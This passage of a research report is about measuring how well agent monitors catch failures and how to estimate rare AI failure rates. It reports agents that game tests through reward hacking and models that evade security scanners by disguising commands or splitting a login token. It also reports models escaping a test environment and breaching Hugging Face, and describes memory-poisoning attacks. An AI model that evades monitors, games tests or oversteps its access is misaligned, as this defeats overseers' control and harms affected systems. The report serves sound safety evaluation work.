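| 2 | Describe the sound runs behind each precision figure. Report the false-positive rate for each type of sound run and recall for each attack pattern | Someone has to sort the runs, and each type needs enough of them. With 225 runs and no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 1%. |
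| 3 | Report tool coverage for every split and include a split with many new tools | Counting calls is trivial. Holding out each of five domains means training five more times, which is cheap for small detectors. |
| 4 | Fix thresholds without using test data and report how they perform on each test set. Use dropout if new tools may appear | No additional data and one more round of training. The published scores will probably look worse. |
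| 5 | Compare with a simple text classifier, and test how far the detector depends on cues that an attacker can influence | A word-count classifier takes an hour or two. Testing the cues requires modified runs and a second round of scoring. |
| 6 | Accompany every test on another benchmark with a control trained on that benchmark, and state how unsuccessful attacks are labeled | Days or weeks, mostly for obtaining labeled runs and converting their format. |
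| 7 | Test ready-made monitors in the same way, using their built-in decision rule at a stated prevalence | One model call per action. For 2,000 runs of six actions, 12,000 calls at four seconds each take about 13 hours in sequence. |

The sixth item carries its own risk because conversion errors are easy to overlook. An early version of the study attached some tool outputs to the wrong calls and cut others short. Correcting these errors changed the recorded outputs in 413 of the 2,686 AgentDojo runs.

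A team with only one day should start with the first item and the word-count baseline from the fifth. These two checks would have shown that the regression's alerts are mostly false at a 2% attack rate and that AgentDrift's classes differ in wording. Before letting a detector block actions automatically, a team also needs the test on another source, preferably its own agent's runs.

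## Estimating the probability of a failure that has hardly ever been seen

Choosing a threshold requires an estimate of how often the failure occurs, but a critical failure may have occurred only once or never. An operator who has seen no failures can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. To learn more without millions of test runs, researchers have adapted methods from physics and engineering. Most of these methods make rare outcomes more frequent during testing, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the increase.

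### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on its failure rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, the agent would complete n runs without a failure less than 5% of the time.

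| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The agent in the earlier million-run example wrongly deletes an account in one run out of 10,000. A test of 10,000 runs would contain no such deletion 37% of the time, so a team could easily run that test, see no deletions and release the agent.

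A large company could do three million test runs. At five minutes each, with 1,000 copies of the agent working in parallel, they would take about ten days. Finding three million realistic tasks and checking every result is harder. The evidence also no longer applies once the operator changes the model, the instructions or the tools. An operator with a million live runs a year would have to leave all of these unchanged for three years to collect three million runs.

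One failure among the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A team that fixes the cause cannot drop the failed run from the count, because the repaired agent is a new agent and needs its own n runs.

The rule also assumes that every failure would have been noticed. If the checks catch only half of all failures, the bound after n runs with no detected failure doubles to 6/n. The correction may be much larger for silent failures, and estimating it requires reading a sample of runs that raised no alert, which the next section covers.

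### How many known failures a recall figure needs

The same reasoning applies to a detector's recall, with known failures in place of runs. If the true recall is R, the detector catches all of k independent failures with probability Rᵏ. A detector with 90% recall has just under a 5% chance of catching 29 out of 29 (0.9²⁹), so one that catches them all probably has a recall above 90%.

| Recall to be shown | Failures needed if the detector catches all of them | Failures needed if it misses one |
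|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

At 100 wrong deletions a year, the operator in the million-run example would need about three and a half months to collect 29 of them and three years to collect 299, provided it found every one. Smaller tests provide very little evidence. For example, the state judge that Setia and colleagues tested caught all six harmful runs, which supports only a recall above 61%.

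The known failures also have to resemble the unknown ones for the estimate of recall to be accurate. A failure that the team found because the detector flagged it is no evidence of recall, since every failure found this way is one the detector caught.

### When runs are not independent

Test suites often repeat each task many times. If an agent's success depends mostly on the task, the repetitions add little information. Suppose each task has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. Then n runs are worth only

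n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For a clean test of 10,000 runs, made up of 100 tasks with 100 runs each, the bound depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

A record without failures gives no way to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count tasks instead of runs.

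Leong (2026) had to make this choice in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, which studies attacks that get an agent to store a malicious rule in its long-term memory. In a later session, the agent looks up the rule and sends data to the attacker by e-mail or by sharing a document. If the agent can read its memory only through a logged tool call, the log of every successful attack should contain a lookup before the data leaves. A detector that searches for this sequence would miss an attack only if the lookup were absent.

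Leong found no missing lookup in 289 successful attacks. If the attacks were independent, the detector's recall would be above roughly 99%. But they came from only 87 distinct scenarios, and repetitions of a scenario nearly always took the same path. Leong had also committed in advance to a target for each experimental group, an upper bound of 10% on the share of attacks without a lookup. With k clean scenarios in a group, the bound Leong used is

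3.84 / (k + 3.84)

This is slightly stricter than the rule of three, and k has to be at least 35 for the bound to fall below 10%. None of the eight groups had that many. The largest contained 62 attacks in 33 scenarios, for a bound of 10.4%, and the smallest number of scenarios was 7, for a bound of 35.4%. Two groups combined would have reached 9.9%, but Leong did not count this because the target applied to single groups. (Leong rejected the detector for a different reason: legitimate e-mails that draw on the agent's memory contain the same sequence.)

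Failures can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

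Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test whenever an accepted cheat was visible.

When agents do influence one another, a failure rate measured on isolated agents may be far too low for a team. Counting each agent as a separate trial also exaggerates the evidence. If 12 networks of 256 agents all ran without a failure, the rule of three applied to 3,072 agents would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate per agent. But if agents in a network tend to fail together, the networks are the independent units, and 12 networks without a failure support only an upper bound of about 22% on the share of networks that would contain one.

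### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends almost all of its runs on outcomes the tester already understands. In importance sampling, the tester draws outputs from an altered model that fails often and gives each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. If p(y) is the probability of output y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the altered one, the estimate from N outputs is

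estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ), with w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

Here Φ(y) is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, so the weight is the product of the ratios for all the tokens in the output.

Suppose each decision an agent makes is a single token, and the agent wrongly deletes an account by selecting the wrong account and then deleting it without asking for confirmation. The tester alters the model to make both mistakes common.

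| | Original model | Altered model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the wrong account | 1% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Then deletes it without asking | 1% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.01% | 25% | 0.0004 |

Suppose six of 20 runs of the altered model end in a wrong deletion. Each of the six has a weight of 0.0004, so the estimate is 6 × 0.0004 / 20 = 0.012%, close to the true 0.01%. Plain sampling would take 10,000 runs to produce one failure on average.

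Now suppose the same failure can also happen in another way. The original model deletes the wrong account while merging duplicate records in a further 0.01% of runs, which brings the true failure rate to 0.02%. The altered model makes this merging error ten times less often. In 4,999 of every 5,000 such tests, the error does not appear and the estimate is around 0.01%, half the true value. In the remaining test it appears once with a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about 10/20, or 50%. The estimate is correct on average over all tests, but in an individual test it is almost always too low and occasionally far too high. A good altered model therefore has to increase the rate of every way the failure can happen, by roughly the same factor.

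Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered model with this aim. Their method needs a surrogate, a score that rises as the failure becomes more likely and that training can increase gradually. It may measure a necessary condition instead of the failure itself. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate could be the probability that it issues a delete command. The method works as follows:

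1. Copy the model and add a small set of trainable weights to the copy.
2. Generate 128 outputs from the copy.
3. Calculate the surrogate S for each output, and a penalty R that measures how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's.
4. Adjust the trainable weights to increase the average of S − λR.
5. Check how uneven the importance weights are. If a few outputs dominate, raise λ to hold the copy closer to the original. If the weights are more even than necessary, lower it.
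6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, 300 times in the main experiments.
7. Freeze the copy, generate fresh outputs and calculate the weighted estimate.

For step 5, the researchers use the effective sample size ratio, (Σw)² / (B × Σw²) for a batch of B outputs. It is 1 if all weights are equal and 1/B if one output has all the weight. The ratio cannot reveal routes to failure that are absent from the batch, so in the example it would not have shown that the merging error was missing.

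The method was tested on 319 rare events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). In most tests, the event was a particular word appearing in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. The true probability of such an event can be calculated precisely by a separate method, so the errors are known. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the truth when each estimate used 128 outputs. For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities of roughly one in 100 million to one in 10 million, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten required about 1,100 outputs after training, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Including training, the method took about 950 times less computation.

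The advantage shrinks for more complicated events. When three words all had to appear, in any order, the method reduced compute by at most a factor of 11, including the compute for training. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 400, the method used about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling because the training was wasted.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method that requires no training. They choose a measurable property φ of the output, such as how hard it is to read, and sample from a tilted distribution, in which each output's probability is proportional to e^(−λφ) p(y), where p(y) is its probability under the original model. They cut an existing text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new text by a rule that favors the desired values of φ. They then combine samples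 from several values of λ to estimate probabilities under the original model. The method can miss isolated kinds of failure, because small edits to an existing text rarely lead to them. When Yang and colleagues ran it on their own word events, with somewhat more compute than their own method used, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Multilevel splitting

Instead of altering the model, a tester can approach a rare failure through a series of less rare stages. Multilevel splitting needs a score s that rises as a sample gets closer to failure, and a failure threshold τ. With intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ, and L₀ so low that every sample exceeds it,

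P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁ | s ≥ L₀) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

If one sample in ten gets from each level to the next, five levels reach a probability of 1 in 100,000. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Score a population of samples, for example 1,000.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of them exceed it.
3. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
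4. Change each copy at random, rejecting changes that take it below the current level.

Once the level reaches τ, the estimate is the product of the shares that survived. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this method to a model's activations. It estimates how often random inputs make a given token a small model's top choice, for probabilities from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Activations suit the method because a tester can change them a little at a time, whereas changing one word of an input may have a large effect. But the procedure draws its activations from a fitted approximation of the real distribution, and any mismatch biases the estimate.

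*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes RARETRAP, a splitting method for models whose internals the tester cannot see. RARETRAP also chooses its levels as it runs, and each level is a more severe event than the one before.

Splitting requires a failure to develop through intermediate stages. An agent that leaks data might first open a confidential file, then write an e-mail, then add an outside address, and each step could raise the score. A deletion in the wrong folder may happen without any earlier sign, so splitting would have no intermediate stage at which to select runs.

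### Weighted ensemble sampling

A related method from molecular simulation copies promising outputs while the model is still writing them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start with N empty outputs that each have a weight of 1/N, and then proceed in stages:

1. Extend every partial output by a few tokens with the unchanged model.
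2. Sort the partial outputs into bins according to how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Give each bin about the same number of places. Fill the places with copies drawn from that bin, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
4. Repeat until the outputs are complete, then add up the weights of those that are failures.

Suppose there are eight partial outputs with a weight of 1/8 each. Seven look ordinary and one looks suspicious.

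| Bin | Outputs before | Total weight | Outputs after | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 7/8 | 4 | 7/32 |
| Suspicious | 1 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/32 |

The model now continues the suspicious beginning four times instead of once. If one of the four continuations ends in failure and nothing else does, the estimate is 1/32. The weights always add up to 1, so one surprising output is less likely to produce a large overestimate than in importance sampling. The estimate is correct on average whichever bins the tester chooses, though poor bins make it more variable.

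The researchers tested the method by estimating how often TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, would continue a given opening in a toxic way. Their reference value, 1.24 in 100,000, rests on only 13 toxic stories among about a million plain samples. Over 40 repetitions with 14,336 samples each, one of the better versions averaged 1.29 in 100,000, 4% above the reference. But single estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the probability being estimated. Plain sampling with the same number of samples would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000, so the method roughly halved the samples needed for the same precision. The best bins came from the model's activations early in the output and from a scoring model later on. A version that used only the scoring model's verdicts did worse than plain sampling.

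Tests on Llama-3.1-8B were used to estimate the probability of harmful answers to dangerous requests. Such answers were not rare, as their probability was 0.25% to 3.8% in the three categories that the main results cover. The estimates, averaged over five repetitions, were off by 14% to 26%.

A practical advantage of the weighted ensemble method is that old samples can be reused when a team changes its definition of a failure. The researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about six times as common. When the bins used activations, estimates from the old samples stayed within about 2% of the new reference value. Two methods that had learned to target the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

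### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

The methods so far mostly ask how often a model fails on one prompt. A deployed system receives many prompts, and a few of them may carry most of the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a deployment much larger than the test:

1. Draw test prompts from the same distribution as the live ones.
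2. Estimate for each prompt the probability p that an output shows the unwanted behavior, for example by sampling 100 outputs.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score.
5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds about the same amount to the highest score. If the worst prompt in 100 typically has a 0.1% chance of producing the behavior and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance, the highest score has risen by 0.41. If it rises by another 0.41 with each further tenfold increase, the chance is 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 12.9% for the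 worst in 100,000.

The researchers applied this method to requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, using Claude models from the 3 and 3.5 generations. With 900 test prompts, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. The researchers also forecast whether any of a large set of system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

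With repeated sampling, the method needs no access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can use it. But it needs at least ten prompts on which the behavior appears. If an agent wrongly deletes an account with the same one-in-a-million chance on every task, 100 runs per task will produce no wrongful deletions, so there will be no line to fit. A forecast from ten points also depends considerably on which prompts are in the test.

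### Errors of the estimates and how to score them

| Method | Model | Probabilities | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | One in a billion to one in ten million | 95% of estimates typically within a factor of 15 |
| Splitting in activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers | One in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | Depends on the scoring rule |
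| Weighted ensemble (Liu, Didier and colleagues) | TinyStories-33M | About 1 in 80,000 | Standard deviation about 1.5 times the estimate |
| Weighted ensemble | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25% to 3.8% | Averages off by 14% to 26% |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | Worst of 90,000 prompts, from 900 | 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten |

Comparing these methods fairly is difficult because a method that finds no failure returns an estimate of zero. Scoring rules that take the logarithm or the reciprocal of the estimate give zero an infinite penalty. Squared error stays finite, but it is small for an estimate of zero. If the true rate is q, the squared error is q² for an estimate of zero and 81q² for an estimate of 10q.

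Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that lets the evaluator choose how much worse an underestimate is. For a true probability q and an estimate p,

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5, and ignoring ε, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive the same penalty. When α is 2, the low estimate's penalty is 4.8 times the high one's. When the evaluator combines many events, a further weight prevents the more common ones from dominating the total loss.

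The value of α, which sets how heavily underestimates are penalized, can change which method scores best. With roughly equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates, splitting in activations beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. With heavy penalties for underestimates, the earlier method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A high α makes sense for critical failures, since an estimate that is ten times too low could lead an operator to release a dangerous agent, while one that is ten times too high leads to extra checks.

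All these scores require the true probability, which an operator does not know for the failure it worries about. The operator can first test a method on a related failure that occurs in about one run in 1,000, which is common enough for plain sampling to estimate reliably.

### From short outputs to long agent runs

Almost all of this evidence comes from short texts and multiple-choice answers, often written by very small models. Agents that call tools over dozens of steps add several difficulties.

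Importance weights become harder to control as runs get longer. If the ratio p/q is 0.99 for every token, the weight of a 50-token output is 0.61. For a run of 10,000 tokens it is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and tiny differences between runs produce enormous differences between their weights. The tools' replies do not add to this problem, because a tool responds to a given call with the same probabilities whichever model made it, so those probabilities cancel in the ratio. Weighted ensemble sampling, like rollback, needs an environment that software can restore, because the tester has to copy everything a half-finished run has changed in order to continue it four times.

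Every method also needs an automatic test that recognizes the failure. If the true rate is one in a million and the test wrongly flags one in 10,000 runs that didn't fail, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. Methods that search for failures can make this worse by steering toward outputs that fool the test, so a person should read a sample of the runs the test flags.

Most of the methods require more than the model's outputs. Importance sampling requires the probability of every token under both the model being tested and the model that generates the samples, and iterative unalignment requires the weights. Customers of closed models can still use extrapolation, splitting methods such as RARETRAP, or a weighted ensemble that sorts outputs using only a score.

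The distribution of tasks must also stay fixed. An estimate for one prompt covers only that prompt. If one task in 10,000 accounts for most of the risk, a sample of 100 tasks will miss it 99% of the time, however accurate the estimate for each sampled task. Dorman and colleagues suggest combining precise estimates for a few prompts with extrapolation to many. Neither method helps against an attacker who studies the agent and writes instructions to suit it, because those instructions do not come from the distribution the operator tested.

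### The 1993 arguments against proof by testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the reliability that aircraft software needs. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000. They also argued that extrapolating from the falling failure rate during debugging would still require too much testing. Running several separately written versions of the software and comparing their outputs helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, which testers cannot establish at such low failure rates. The same problem applies to combining several agent detectors, because their errors may overlap.

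Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record predicts. If an observer begins by considering every failure rate equally plausible and then sees n clean runs, the probability that the next n runs will also be clean is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

or about one half. A year without a wrong deletion therefore gives only even odds of another such year. Anyone who wants much more confidence has to bring other evidence, such as knowledge of the design, and they doubted that such evidence could close the gap for complex software.

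One reply is that an observer often does have good reason to think a failure impossible. Strigini and Povyakalo developed this idea in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). Suppose an observer is 90% sure, before any testing, that an agent cannot delete accounts, perhaps because its login lacks the permission. After n runs without a failure, the probability of a failure in the next n is at most 2.6%, however often the observer thinks the agent would delete accounts if it could. Most of this confidence comes from the initial 90%, and the rest comes from testing.

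Another option is to divide the claim into parts that are easier to support. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analyzed systems in which a complicated component works alongside one simple enough that it may have no faults. If an agent attempts a wrong deletion in at most one run in 10,000, and there is at most a 1% chance that the software blocking such deletions contains any fault, the probability of a wrong deletion in a run is at most one in a million. Supporting the first figure takes about 30,000 test runs without a wrong attempt, while testing the one-in-a-million claim directly would take about three million clean runs. The second figure has to come from proof or inspection, because no number of successful tests can show that a program has no faults.

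Rare-event sampling is a newer approach that was not available for most software in 1993, because a conventional program gives no indication of how close it came to failing. A language model assigns a probability to every token it could have written, and the methods above use these probabilities to estimate the probability of failures far too rare to observe. They reduce the testing needed to account for randomness in the model's own choices, but the operator still has to establish which tasks the agent will meet and how often.

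## Running a monitor live and estimating what it misses

In live use, an operator no longer has to guess which tasks the agent will meet, because customers and employees supply them. But reviewers label only the runs that raised an alert, so the operator doesn't know how many failures the monitor missed and can't calculate recall. If reviewers confirm 100 failures in a year, recall is 90% if the monitor missed another 11 and 10% if it missed another 900, but the operator's records look the same in both cases. A fall in the number of alerts could mean that the agent has improved, or that an update has given its failures a form the monitor doesn't recognize.

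### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its employees use. A language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives everything the agent read, its tool calls and its reasoning, and assigns a severity level to suspicious runs. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Of the tens of millions of runs the monitor had examined, about 1,000 raised an alert of moderate severity and none reached the highest level. OpenAI found no sabotage or scheming, but some agents had disguised commands to get past a security check, called other copies of themselves to avoid a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet.

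If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 20 million on the share of runs that would trigger a top-level alert, since none did. That share is the rate at which such events occur multiplied by the rate at which the monitor recognizes them, and both rates are unknown. If the monitor recognizes one in ten, about 30 events could have occurred, and if it recognizes none, the absence of alerts sets no upper limit on how many did. The monitor also could not reach slightly under 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. That could be up to 20,000 runs, and they are not a random sample of the traffic.

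OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported themselves, along with other behavior. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because employees report what they notice. An invented example shows how misleading such a comparison can be:

| Kind of failure | Number | Reported by employees | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 20 | 100 |
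| Silent | 400 | 0 | 40 |

The monitor flags all 20 reported failures but catches only 140 of the 500 total failures, a recall of 28%. Checking the monitor against employee reports would give a fair estimate of recall only if employees were equally likely to notice the failures it catches and the ones it misses. The monitor and the agents may also share blind spots, since the same company trained both. OpenAI also has older models check each run, which helps to the extent that their errors differ from the monitor's.

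OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When a scanner blocked it from using a login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Each action looked acceptable when judged alone. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it.

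In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of about 900 hacking tasks, and went looking for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and OpenAI named its models as the source on July 21.

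The figures from March describe employees' coding agents, so they were no evidence about the safety of evaluations like this one. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and inference runs that used tools. Its new system works in stages:

1. Small classifiers check the model's activations at every token it writes.
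2. Automated investigators, each more thorough and expensive than the last, examine anything suspicious, including the full sequence of actions.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern.
4. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

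OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers. Monitoring more runs removes one reason for missed failures, but the monitor's recall on the runs it covers is still unknown.

### Auditing runs that raised no alert

The direct way to estimate misses is to read some of the unflagged runs:

1. Choose a period and a kind of failure, and list every run from that period.
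2. Review the alerts and count the confirmed failures.
3. Draw a random sample of the unflagged runs.
4. Have people examine each sampled run as carefully as they would examine an alert, including what the agent actually changed.
5. Multiply the share of failures in the sample by the number of unflagged runs to estimate the misses.

Suppose agents complete a million runs, reviewers confirm 100 critical failures among the alerts, and an audit of 3,000 unflagged runs finds none. The upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged runs is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Nearly all of the million runs are unflagged, so the monitor may have missed up to about 1,000 failures. Recall could be anywhere from 9% (100/1,100) to 100%.

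At ten minutes and $5 per run, a useful lower bound soon becomes expensive:

| Unflagged runs audited, all sound | Failures the monitor may have missed | Lowest plausible recall | Hours of reading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 500 | $15,000 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 50% | 5,000 | $150,000 |
| 300,000 | 8 | 92% | 50,000 | $1,500,000 |

Finding one failure among the 3,000 audited runs changes the best estimate a great deal, to 333 missed failures and a recall of 23%. The 95% interval for recall is then about 5% to 92%, so the audit shows that the monitor misses failures but gives little idea of how many. Examining the missed run may reveal why the monitor failed to flag it.

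### Sampling suspicious runs more often

Most monitors give every run a score, and a run just below the threshold is more likely to be a failure than one with a very low score. An auditor can therefore read a larger share of the higher-scoring runs below the threshold, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If the auditor reads one run in 25 from some group, each failure found there counts as 25 in the estimate. The table shows the same 3,000 audits divided between two groups.

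| Unflagged runs | Number | Audited | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the threshold | 50,000 | 2,000 | 25 | 8 | 200 |
| Lower score | 950,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor missed an estimated 200 failures, which gives an estimated recall of 33%. A simple random sample of 3,000 runs would have contained fewer than one of these failures on average.

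The audit gains this precision by sampling fewer low-scoring runs. With only 1,000 of them audited, up to 2,850 failures could remain among them, compared with about 1,000 after a simple random sample. Each failure found among these runs would add 950 to the estimate. These failures matter most to an operator who worries about blind spots, because the monitor rates them as harmless. An audit guided by the monitor's score is good at finding near misses, but the operator should reserve a substantial part of the sample for low-scoring runs.

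The social network Pinterest uses a more flexible version of this method every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the estimator. Adapted to agent runs, where each run counts once, it is

estimated failure rate = Σ(yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

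Here yᵢ is 1 if sampled run i is a failure and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability of drawing that run. The probability is proportional to s^γ + ε, where s is the risk score and γ controls how strongly the sample favors high scores. The small constant ε gives every run some chance of being drawn, because the estimate would leave out failures in any runs that could never be drawn.

Across three policy areas at Pinterest, sampling with the score found 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as sampling by views alone. In a simulation with violations at about 0.5%, setting γ to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by 46%, about the same gain as taking 3.4 times as many samples. With γ at 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the result. With a less informative score, the estimate stayed correct on average but the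 interval widened by up to 63%, so reaching the same precision would take more audits.

Dobi and colleagues also found that the measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed reports from users, which is another reason not to use reports to measure recall.

Even a well-designed sample gives wide intervals relative to the failure rate when failures are rare. For a rate θ and n equally weighted samples, the interval is about ±1.96 × √(θ/n). An interval of plus or minus half the rate takes about 1,500 samples at a rate of 1%, but about 154,000 at a rate of 0.01%. If the audit finds no failures, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width, so the operator should use the rule of three instead.

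### Using a model as the auditor

Pinterest can afford this because a language model does most of the labeling, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But the model's false positives can swamp the count of a rare failure. If its recall is r, its false-positive rate is f and the true failure rate is θ, the measured rate is

measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose 0.01% of a million unflagged runs are failures, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. The model would label 90 failures correctly and about 1,000 sound runs wrongly, so the measured rate is 11 times the true one. An operator who knows r and f can solve the equation for θ:

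θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

But the correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If the operator believes that f is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the corrected rate is 0.021%, twice the true rate. Estimating such a small f precisely requires people to check many thousands of sound runs.

For critical failures, a simpler approach is for a person to read every run that the model labels as a failure. The model could then audit 300,000 of the unflagged runs. If it wrongly labeled 1% of them as failures, people would read 3,000 runs, as many as in the original audit. If they found no failures, the number of possible misses would fall from about 1,000 to about 10.

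That improvement depends on the auditing model detecting failures that the monitor missed, but both models may miss the same failures, as can happen in a two-stage detector. People still need to read a random sample of the runs that both models passed.

### Planting failures in the live system

An operator can also plant failures and count how many the monitor catches. For example, a test agent might try to delete a dummy customer account while ordinary agents are working. Because the operator knows about every planted failure, they can calculate the monitor's recall on them without an audit.

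Planted failures test every stage between the agent and the person who should intervene. Suppose the operator plants 30 wrong deletions in a month. The monitor raises an alert on 28, and reviewers, who don't know which runs are tests, recognize 24 of those. The monitor's recall is 93%, but the recall of the whole process is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 92%.

Human reviewers sometimes dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors had flagged flawed training environments, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating. In some cases reviewers had treated the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

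As in a benchmark, the recall figure applies only to failures like the planted ones. People also tend to plant failures in systems where monitoring works. Planted failures would not have revealed that some of OpenAI's tool-using runs had no monitor, unless somebody had thought to plant them in those runs.

Replaying a past failure makes the test more realistic. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations with the new monitor in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI notes that the model does not necessarily misbehave again in a replay. Replays in which it behaves well should not count toward recall, because they contain nothing for the monitor to catch.

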